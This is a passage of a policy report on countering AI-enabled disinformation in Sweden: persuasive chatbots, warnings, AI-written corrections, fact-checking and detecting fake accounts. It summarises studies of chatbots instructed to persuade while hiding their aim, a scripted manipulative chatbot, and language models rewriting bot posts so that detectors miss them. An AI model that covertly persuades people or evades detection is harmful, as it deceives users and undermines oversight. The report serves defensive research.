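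Mohamed concludes that people mostly believed what fitted their politics. They rejected an excuse from a politician they disliked, and many doubted the survival of a commander whose death they would have welcomed. The evidence is limited, because the most-liked comments on X don't represent Sudanese opinion and "distrust" could mean distrust of the person rather than the recording. Still, the Hemedti case shows that false claims about AI can spread widely in a country where, according to Mohamed, AI fakes were still rare.

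Swedish educators have begun to worry about teaching too much doubt. *Visual Disinformation and Visual Literacy* (Karlsson, Ördén and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by the Psychological Defence Agency, warns in its foreword that a one-sided emphasis on source criticism can make people distrust information in general. The foreword describes a shift towards "source trust", which means also teaching people which sources deserve belief. The agency's own page, *AI and malign information influence*, presents source criticism as the countermeasure to AI, though it also acknowledges that people may suspect real material. A lesson that ended with pupils finding a video and confirming that it was authentic would give them practice in both source criticism and source trust.

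### Whether weak demand limits the damage

People often ignore most propaganda, which makes losing these six conditions matter less. Millions of Pravda articles have attracted very few direct readers. Mohamed found that what Sudanese people wanted to believe mattered more than the number of fakes. The Psychological Defence Agency also points out that information spreads only if people share it. The number of AI-made articles is therefore a poor measure of danger.

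Ferrara suggests that an operator could get around weak demand by writing a different story for each small group, giving everyone something they want. That is plausible, but in the British experiments, tailoring an argument to the individual added less than half a point on a 100-point scale. Tailoring may help an operator win attention, which those experiments did not test because all participants were paid to take part.

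The argument from demand is much weaker when people are already looking for an answer. The Dane who asked about the pilot was already interested, and Copilot passed on the website's content. A website with 1,000 visitors a month can mislead many more people when a chatbot repeats its claims. During a flood or a power cut, people will watch almost any footage that seems to show what is happening, and the reviewers of crisis videos failed to recognise about four in ten AI clips. Someone who wants to deny a genuine recording doesn't need an audience for a fake, only for people to know how good fakes have become.

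An agency with a limited budget should therefore worry less about the total volume of AI content and more about the questions people ask chatbots when something has just happened. If a rumour spreads about postal votes in Gothenburg, the agency should check what the main chatbots answer in Swedish and make sure the election authority has published a clear page that the chatbots can find.

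## Can people be prepared for a chatbot that is trying to persuade them?

A short warning can prepare people for a persuasive chatbot, at least for the next few minutes. In experiments on political topics, a few sentences shown just before the conversation cut the chatbot's effect by up to half. A label saying only that people are talking to an AI makes no difference, probably because they already know. No trial has tested whether a warning still works a week later, and some warnings also seem to make people resist accurate corrections.

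### How recognising persuasion helps people resist it

The theory behind these warnings dates from 1994, when the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright described "persuasion knowledge", meaning what people know about who tries to persuade them, why and how. Suppose a man in a shop tells a woman that a coat suits her. If she takes him for another customer, she may simply believe him. If she then notices his staff badge, she remembers that he may earn commission and looks in the mirror for reasons to disagree, which psychologists call counterarguing. The coat may still suit her, but she no longer just takes his word for it.

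Three kinds of notice might have the same effect on someone using a chatbot:

- A general warning tells people that chatbots can persuade or mislead, without saying what this one is doing.
- An AI label tells people that they are talking to a machine.
- Intent disclosure tells people that this chatbot is trying to persuade them, and of what.

A government can issue a general warning whenever it likes. Only someone who knows a chatbot's instructions can disclose its intent.

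### A warning before the conversation

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a general warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. In the first, GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy with 1,992 people. In the second, Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 political questions with each of 1,216 people. One question was whether more emphasis on traditional family ties would solve many of the country's problems. The chatbot argued against each person's view, or in a random direction if that view was near the middle.

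Some randomly chosen participants first read a warning that chatbots "may present information in a biased or selective way" and that someone can prompt them to manipulate people. Across both experiments, the warnings reduced belief change by 48 percent (confidence interval 37 to 60 percent). General trust in AI fell by less than one point on a 100-point scale, which could easily be chance.

In the second experiment, another group also learned which side the chatbot would argue for, but this made no clear difference. That is encouraging for a psychological defence agency, which will rarely know what a hostile chatbot has been told to say.

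The 48 percent figure is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. On a 100-point scale, the average shift without a warning was 8.4 points, and warnings reduced it by about 2 points, or only about a quarter. The two calculations weight the experiments and topics differently, so the higher figure could still be right, but a cautious planner should expect a reduction of between a quarter and a half.

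People who have just read that a chatbot might manipulate them may also be reluctant to admit that it changed their minds. The first experiment slightly reduces this problem because its measure included choosing which of two organisations should receive a $100 donation.

### Why an AI label makes so little difference

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared an AI label with a disclosure of the chatbot's intent among 1,500 British adults. The same chatbot argued for one of 60 policies, which the researchers had chosen because earlier participants changed their minds about them fairly easily.

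| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| A card and a banner saying that they were talking to an AI | 13.1 points |
| The same AI label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The third group saw a card that warned, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." The card named the policy, quoted the chatbot's instructions and disclosed that the chatbot had been told to hide its aim. People had to keep the card on screen for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the main point throughout the conversation.

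People noticed the AI label, since 98 percent of those who saw only that label remembered it afterwards. But it gave them no new information, because 98 or 99 percent of every group, including the one with no label, knew that they had talked to an AI. Almost 30 percent of the unlabelled group even remembered a label they had not been shown.

The response to intent disclosure fits persuasion knowledge theory. People who saw the disclosure reported more counterarguing and found the chatbot more manipulative, though they were not clearly angrier. They also wrote slightly more messages than the group with no notice, so they had not given up on the conversation. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about counterarguing after measuring attitudes, so they can't show that counterarguing caused the smaller shift in attitudes. They also can't tell which part of the card mattered, since learning that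 a chatbot has been instructed to hide its aim may put people off more than learning that it has an aim.

An AI label can also fail to make a message less persuasive when it tells people something new. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as allowing drug imports. Only 31 percent of those who saw no label thought an AI had written it. Yet the message was about equally persuasive whether it was attributed to an AI, attributed to a human expert or left unlabelled. This may be because readers can judge an argument for importing drugs without knowing who wrote it. The AI label also described the model as an "expert", which may have offset some distrust.

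A picture is different because people treat it as evidence that something happened. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports that labels on posts with AI-made images reduced belief in the posts' main claims by 0.21 to 0.25 standard deviations.

An AI label may also matter when people would otherwise think they were talking to a person. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that argued against Covid-19 conspiracy theories. Belief fell by about 7 points when people knew the chatbot was an AI, and by about 13 when the researchers had told them it was human. The researchers left out 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, which may have made the difference look larger. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found no meaningful difference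 in a similar experiment on conspiracy theories in general. Still, there is a stronger case for labelling an AI-run account that poses as a nurse from Malmö than for labelling ChatGPT, which people already know is an AI.

### What this means for Article 50

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". According to the European Commission, Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026) explains that the rules should help people recognise AI and so reduce the risk of deception and manipulation.

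The British experiment suggests that the label will do little to reduce persuasion by an ordinary chatbot. Participants were so clearly talking to an AI that the rule's exception for obvious cases might well have applied, and adding the label made no difference. The rule could help more with accounts that people mistake for humans, but a hostile operator who runs such accounts has no reason to obey it.

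Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that the law should also cover a system's purpose. They suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require adverts to name their sponsors but do not govern chatbots. This would be useful against a company or party that wants to stay within the law.

It would also put honest campaigns at a disadvantage. People who saw the intent disclosure thought the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A campaign that complied would therefore lose about half its persuasive effect and some goodwill, while one that lied would keep both until it was caught. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want disclosures to be binding and auditable. An auditor could, for example, compare what a company tells its users with the instructions it gives its chatbot.

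### When people know and still follow the chatbot

Disclosure was much less effective in a shopping experiment. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a fifth of the titles were sponsored. With an ordinary search page, 22.4 percent chose a sponsored title, compared with 61.2 percent with a chatbot that promoted those titles. When the researchers warned people beforehand and marked the titles "Sponsored", 55.5 percent still chose one, a drop that could be due to chance.

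People may not have minded the sponsorship, since choosing a free novel that someone paid to promote does them little harm. Many also seem not to have taken in the warning. When the researchers later revealed which books were sponsored, about 5 percent of participants who had seen the warning swapped their book for a dollar, much the same share as among those who had seen no warning. People have learned to skip the familiar word "sponsored", but a card that fills the screen for ten seconds is harder to ignore.

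Salvi and colleagues also told one version of the chatbot to hide its intent. Only 15 percent of its users noticed any bias, but it was also less persuasive, with 40.7 percent choosing a sponsored book. Concealment therefore reduces persuasion, as it did in the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, where the covert chatbot hardly changed opinions. But a hostile operator does not have to be so subtle. The chatbot in the British experiment openly argued for a policy and hid only its instruction to persuade, and it still moved people by more than 12 points.

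Warnings have also failed when the AI makes no argument. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues while an AI offered slanted ways to finish their sentences. Their attitudes moved towards the AI's position, and most did not notice the bias. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the team had warned participants before and after the task and "nothing helped".

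One possible reason is that a suggested ending gives people no argument to counter, and anyone who accepts it makes the argument themselves. That can't be the whole explanation, because Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that the suggestions could influence even people who ignored them.

It is also not enough to ask people whether a disclosure made a chatbot less convincing. *Sensed but Not Told (2026)* studied a chatbot that secretly adapted to people's physiological signals. After a disclosure, people rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but the direction of their attitudes did not change in the same way. The disclosure always came halfway through the session, so the lower ratings may also reflect people getting tired of the conversation.

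### Warnings during the conversation

Software could warn people as a chatbot tries to manipulate them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built AI Watchdog, a cartoon dog that sits beside the conversation and barks when a second AI model detects manipulation. In their experiment, 150 Americans planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a partly scripted chatbot. At set points it flattered them, favoured a brand, claimed to have human memories, introduced topics they hadn't asked about or gave careless advice.

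| Help that people received | How often they followed the slanted advice |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| A briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| A briefing, plus writing an example of manipulation | 59.3% |
| A warning during the chat that they could dismiss | 53.7% |
| A warning during the chat that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warning had a statistically clear effect. In one choice, half of the people without help picked a lower-rated, more expensive hotel over the alternative, compared with 13 percent of those who got the warning. But each group had only 30 people, which is too few to rank the four kinds of help. The effects of the briefings narrowly missed statistical significance, so the study is only weak evidence that preparing people in advance fails.

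The warnings changed people's choices but did not make them better at pointing out manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious messages, yet 80 percent never flagged a manipulative one. This fits poorly with persuasion knowledge theory, which holds that people recognise a persuasion attempt before they resist it. Perhaps people became generally more careful when warned, or they recognised the manipulation but didn't bother to flag it.

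False alarms would be a problem in everyday use. In the group whose warnings could be dismissed, the software raised about nine alerts per person at points where the chatbot was scripted to manipulate, and about four at other points. Some of those four may have been justified, because the chatbot improvised much of its wording. The experiment counted only how often people followed slanted advice, so it doesn't show whether the alerts also put them off good advice.

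A tool like this has to read private conversations, which is a good reason for a state agency not to run it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues used a model that anyone can download, partly so that a later version could run on the user's own device. A consumer organisation could offer that version, but it would first need testing on political conversations, where a one-sided set of true facts is much harder to detect than flattery.

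### Lessons about how chatbots work

Schools could try to make people more careful by teaching them how chatbots produce their answers. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested a game in which people play a language model in training. Players predict the next word, imitate sample answers and choose the answer that would earn a higher reward. The game also shows how a model can use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade.

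The researchers randomly assigned 274 Americans to play the game or watch a video about the history of AI. Each person then met a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money out of them for no good cause, or recommended a hotel. The players' odds of going along with the chatbot were 42 percent lower than the video group's. If half of the video group went along, about 37 percent of the players would. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 4 to 65 percent lower odds.

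The game seems to have reduced persuasion in all three situations, including the appeal for a real charity. Fan and colleagues point out that among people who paid, players gave more to the charity and less to the scam. But these groups were small and the game had already affected who paid, so the result doesn't show whether players became more discerning or just more reluctant to pay.

Komissarov argues for longer, less comfortable lessons. In his course, students use AI for increasingly serious tasks until it fails, for instance by inventing a reference. They also practise deciding whether to accept an answer, check it or ask an expert. He thinks people who have been fooled will be more careful than people who have only heard that AI makes mistakes. His evidence so far is informal observation from his teaching, and he says the theory still needs testing. Orchinik and Rand's results show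 that telling people can help for a few minutes. Experience might help for longer, and schools have the time to try it.

### Whether a warning also blunts good advice

Counterarguing can lead people to reject true claims as well as false ones. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested this with 2,144 Americans who held an economic misconception, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. They instructed ChatGPT to argue truthfully for the view most academic economists hold. Warning people that ChatGPT was biased against their own party reduced its success in correcting the misconception by 28 percent. The warning also lowered trust in AI and made people argue back more.

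This warning was harsher and more partisan than Orchinik and Rand's. A milder notice, mentioning bias in general and the companies' efforts to correct it, did significantly less damage. A government should therefore avoid suggesting that chatbots favour one party. A hostile operator might spread that claim to make people harder to correct. American politicians already accuse chatbots of political bias for their own reasons.

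A rough calculation shows why the side effect matters. Suppose a country put a warning on every chatbot, and this cut misleading persuasion by 48 percent and accurate persuasion by 28 percent. If m is the share of persuasive conversations that mislead people, the warning would do more good than harm only if:

48 × m > 28 × (1 − m)

That is true when m is above about 37 percent. The calculation assumes that every conversation has the same effect and matters equally, and it combines figures from two different warnings. But if most persuasive conversations are accurate, as they may well be on the main commercial chatbots, a warning on all of them could leave people worse informed. This is less of a problem for intent disclosure, because it appears only on chatbots that someone has told to persuade.

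### What a national programme could use

A general warning suits a national programme because it does not depend on the attacker's cooperation, but it is hard to deliver at the right time. Participants in the experiments started talking to the chatbot almost immediately after reading the warning. Sweden can't put a notice on a chatbot that a hostile state runs, so it would have to warn people through schools, libraries or its "Don't Be Fooled" campaign, often weeks before they needed the warning. None of the experiments tested such a delay.

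Reminders could help, as with prebunking, but people may stop noticing them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite computer security research in which people got used to repeated warnings, although changing a warning's appearance slowed this. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that the effect of intent disclosure could weaken in the same way, but they showed each person the disclosure only once.

The wording of a warning matters too, because someone who believes they are arguing with a person on X may never think of a warning about chatbots, even if the account is run by AI. An agency would do better to warn people about any stranger who has a ready answer to everything, and to suggest asking what that stranger wants and what they have left out.

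Even when a warning works, a chatbot can still persuade people a good deal. Participants who had read the chatbot's instructions still moved 6.3 points towards its position, though on issues where persuasion was fairly easy. They also had to exchange at least two rounds of messages with it. Outside an experiment, some would have closed the window when they saw the disclosure and avoided the persuasion completely, but no trial has measured how many.

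A psychological defence agency could settle several of these questions with one experiment. It would warn a random half of the participants, wait a month, and then, without a reminder, have everyone talk to either an accurate chatbot or a misleading one. If the warned group resisted the misleading chatbot and still learned from the accurate one, the warning would have made them more discerning. If they resisted both equally, it would only have made them more sceptical, and the agency should not issue it nationwide.

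## Can defenders use AI to match the scale of the attack?

Defenders can use AI to write corrections as fast as attackers write propaganda, but that doesn't make people read them. The best evidence that AI can help comes from experiments in which a chatbot argued against people's false beliefs, though nearly all the participants were paid to take part. AI is less reliable at judging news headlines, and people who run fake accounts can adapt to AI detection.

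### Conversations that correct false beliefs

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence for about eight minutes, while a control group discussed something else with it. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent and had not recovered two months later. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker checked claims the chatbot had made and rated 99.2 percent of them true and the rest misleading.

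In 2026 the journal Science published an expression of concern about the paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data that September, with 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and still found a reduction in belief of about 20 percent. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

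Later trials have mostly found similar results. Velez and colleagues cite a review by Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and Kobi Hackenburg in which AI conversations reduced conspiracy belief by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. The average for ordinary fact-checks was 0.29, although the studies covered different beliefs. The method also works on election denial. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) tested it on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Those who believed most strongly changed their views most, perhaps partly because their belief had more room to decrease.

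In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature at a time to find out why the conversations work. The table shows how far belief fell on a 100-point scale in their first experiment.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 points |
| Chatbot told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
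| People told that the chatbot would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Chatbot told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only removing the facts made a clear difference. The groups were too small to detect anything but large differences, so the other versions may still differ somewhat. In a second experiment with a newer model, one message written for the individual had about 79 percent of the effect of a full conversation. That makes the method much easier to use, because an agency could answer an email or a forwarded rumour with a single reply.

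### Correcting rumours about something that has just happened

Old conspiracy theories are relatively easy to rebut, because people have spent decades collecting the evidence against them. A psychological defence agency more often has to deal with claims about an event from last week. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could rebut such new theories after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Between three and eleven days after the event, the researchers recruited people who suspected a conspiracy.

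The conversations reduced belief by about 7 points in both cases, compared with talking about an unrelated subject. They reduced it by about 6 points more than a fixed list of the known facts did. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the chatbot relied less on evidence and more on pointing out how little anyone knew yet, which an honest official could also do. The chatbot did not make people trust the official explanation more, possibly because there wasn't a clear one.

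It is unclear whether talking to the chatbot about one event makes people less suspicious about the next. People who had discussed the first Trump shooting with it were less likely, two months later, to think that the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden. But people who had discussed Kirk's death were just as suspicious as others about a church shooting in Michigan a few weeks afterwards. An agency should probably expect to correct each rumour separately.

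### Who would choose to have such a conversation?

These experiments show what happens when believers sit through a rebuttal, but few do so without being paid. Even among the paid participants in the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, 5 percent of those assigned to the conversation dropped out before the final question, compared with under 1 percent of those who got a single message.

The people who use a correction service may be those who need it least. Wang (2026), in *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, had Americans check climate claims with ChatGPT, and those who already accepted the scientific consensus tended to find the results more credible. Pooling three experiments, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that the corrective effect grew with trust in AI, but was still almost 11 points among people with fairly low trust. So distrustful people can be persuaded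 if they take part in the conversation. But if only 2 percent of believers used a service that lowered their belief by 13 points, the average among all believers would fall by about a quarter of a point.

There is more demand for quick answers. Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand counted more than 1.6 million English-language requests on X in 2025 for the chatbots Grok or Perplexity to check something. Nobody had to persuade these users to visit a government website, and because they ask in public, onlookers see the answers too.

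A state with little money may therefore do more good by improving the answers of chatbots that people already use than by building a new one. In a test by NPR and NewsGuard, popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods from China, Iran and Russia, and were less likely than search engines to spread them uncritically (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). The AI summaries above search results did worse, and many people read those without choosing to consult an AI.

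### Prebunking messages written by AI

Writing a new prebunking message for every rumour takes time. In *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024) tried to remove that delay by writing one set of instructions that a model could reuse for any rumour. They also gave the model the official answers to common questions about election security.

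Before the 2024 American election, 4,293 registered voters each read an AI-written article. About half read a refutation of one of five election myths, such as hacked voting machines, and the rest read about working from home. Everyone then read a persuasive human-written article promoting the myth. On a scale from 0 to 10, belief in the myth rose from 4.89 to 5.32 among people who had read about working from home, and fell slightly, from 4.85 to 4.78, among those who had read the refutation. The prebunking therefore worked mainly by stopping the propaganda from raising belief in the myth.

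Some of the protection remained a week later, but not clearly for confidence in the national vote count. That confidence fell in both groups after they read the propaganda. It fell less among people who had read the refutation, but a week later the groups no longer clearly differed. For a programme meant to protect trust in elections, this disappointing result matters more than the protection that remained.

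Articles that people had reviewed worked no better than those nobody had checked. Linegar and colleagues conclude that effective prebunking no longer needs human effort in proportion to the number of rumours. That is true of writing the articles, but people had refined the instructions over several rounds, and an election authority had supplied the facts. The experiment also had no group that read a prebunking article written entirely by a person, so it can't show whether AI writes better or worse ones than people do.

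If a rumour spread about postal votes in Gothenburg, Swedish officials could use the same method to draft a response in several languages within minutes. Someone should still spend ten minutes reading the draft, because a false statement about postal votes under the election authority's name would do more damage than a short delay. Officials would then have to get the response to voters, which AI does little to speed up.

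### Automated fact-checking

An AI fact-checker can do harm even when it is usually right about false news. In 2024, Matthew DeVerna and colleagues showed Americans political headlines with verdicts from an early version of ChatGPT. It identified 90 percent of the false headlines, but it labelled most of the true ones uncertain and some of them false. Overall, the verdicts did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones, whereas human fact-checks did. People became less likely to believe true headlines that the model had labelled false, and more likely to believe false ones it had labelled uncertain.

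Current models can search the web, so they should confirm recent news much more often. But a fact-checker's accuracy on false headlines is still a poor guide to its usefulness, because most news is true. Suppose a tool checks 950 true stories and 50 false ones. If it flags 90 percent of the false stories and 5 percent of the true ones, it produces 45 correct warnings and about 48 wrong ones. An agency that used this tool on every story would teach people to distrust news in general.

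More encouragingly, Renault and colleagues found in an experiment with about 1,600 Americans that AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of beliefs about as much as professional ones do. But on posts that human fact-checkers had also rated, the Grok and Perplexity bots on X agreed with them only 55 to 58 percent of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64 percent of the time. When people knew that a verdict came from Grok, which Elon Musk's company runs, their response also depended on their political party. A government-run chatbot could easily have the same problem.

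People also find it hard to notice when a friendly chatbot is wrong. Penn State researchers found that the more conversational a chatbot was, the more people trusted it, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that giving people a way to check the answers made them more sceptical of the chatbot. A fact-checking service therefore doesn't need to be chatty, but it should link every verdict to its sources.

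Community Notes on X offer a way to combine AI's speed with human judgement. Soham De and colleagues used a model to combine several existing notes on a post into one. When people compared the result with the best existing note, they preferred the AI's version about 75 percent of the time. Since July 2025, X has also let AI programs write notes from scratch, but human raters still decide which notes appear.

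This is a sensible division of labour, though it limits how much time AI can save. Notes usually appear too late to prevent most reposts. AI could help a great deal if most of that delay comes from finding and writing them. But if most of it comes from waiting for enough people with different views to vote, writing notes faster will mainly increase the number waiting for votes.

### Detecting AI-run accounts

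Software can look for fake accounts by examining what they write, how they behave, or how they are connected to others. AI has most weakened detection based on writing. In 2023, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer described 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to post text written by ChatGPT. They found the network because some accounts had accidentally posted the model's standard refusals, which identify it as an AI and which a more careful operator would have filtered out. Software designed to recognise AI-written text could not reliably distinguish the accounts from those of real people.

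In 2024, Shangbin Feng and colleagues tested language models both for detecting bots and for helping bots evade detection. Models trained on 1,000 labelled examples detected bots up to 9 percent better than the best earlier methods. But when the researchers used language models to rewrite the bots' posts and profiles, the performance of existing detectors fell by up to 30 percent. An attacker who can test accounts against a detector before using them has an advantage, which is a good reason for platforms not to publish exactly how they detect bots.

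Detectors can also look for manipulation in the text, whoever wrote it. In *Proactive Defense*, Volkova, Dupree and colleagues (2025) tested how well several models identified 23 persuasion techniques. They scored the models from 0 to 1 on each technique, where a high score requires both finding the technique and raising few false alarms. Models generally did well on appeals to fear or authority, but several scored below 0.2 on red herrings and attacks on someone's reputation. Even a detector with a perfect score would not help much against AI-run accounts, because they can avoid such techniques altogether.

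False alarms are a serious problem because most accounts are real. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to an AI-run network, and a detector catches 90 percent of the fakes while wrongly flagging 1 percent of real people. It would flag 900 fake accounts and almost 10,000 real ones. If the platform suspended them all, more than nine in ten of the suspended accounts would belong to real people. No published study appears to give these error rates for a current AI-run network on a real platform, partly because nobody outside the operation has a full list of its accounts.

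Such a detector can still choose which accounts an analyst examines first for shared servers, payments and posting times.

### Should a government argue with its own citizens?

A state that runs a persuasive chatbot could damage the trust it is trying to protect. The same kind of chatbot can talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them, so citizens would have to trust the government to use it only to promote the truth. Sweden's wartime information board lost that trust after its secret attempts to "balance" propaganda became known. A secret chatbot would also bring little benefit, judging by the eight-week American experiment.

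A chatbot that discloses its aim might be less persuasive. Disclosure halved a chatbot's effect when it argued for a policy in Britain. In *Just the Facts*, disclosure made no clear difference, but the estimate ranges from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of 2.5, on an effect of about 11, so disclosure may not have reduced the effect at all or may have reduced it substantially. Disclosure may weaken corrections of false claims less than arguments for a policy, because people can accept a fact from someone whose motives they doubt.

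A government's name on the chatbot could matter more than the chatbot's stated purpose. In one of the 2024 experiments, the conversations worked better on people who trusted institutions more. A corrective chatbot is most needed for people who suspect the authorities of hiding something, but they have the least reason to believe one that the authorities run. Researchers could easily test this by giving people the same answers under the name of a ministry, a university or a public broadcaster, but no published trial seems to have done so.

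The best argument in favour is that the state needs only a chatbot that informs people, since the version told only to inform reduced conspiracy belief about as much as the one told to persuade. An election authority could therefore offer a service that answers questions about postal votes, links to the rules and tells users when it can't answer. People could use it or ignore it, like a telephone helpline. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue that people should trust an AI source only if it is demonstrably competent and others can check its claims. A public service could meet the second condition by publishing its instructions and sources and letting outsiders test it.

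Such a service should still answer only factual questions within the authority's remit and stay out of arguments about whether Sweden should belong to NATO. It should also avoid disputes in which the state is a party. A parent whose child social services have taken into care needs a lawyer, and a government chatbot that rebutted the parent's account would confirm their worst suspicions.

Privacy is the other difficulty, because corrective conversations work by asking people what they believe and why. If a ministry kept the transcripts, it would have a list of citizens who distrust it. Libraries or a public broadcaster could run the service instead, without requiring a login or storing conversations. The government would learn less about which rumours were spreading, but it could still count questions by topic without knowing who asked them.
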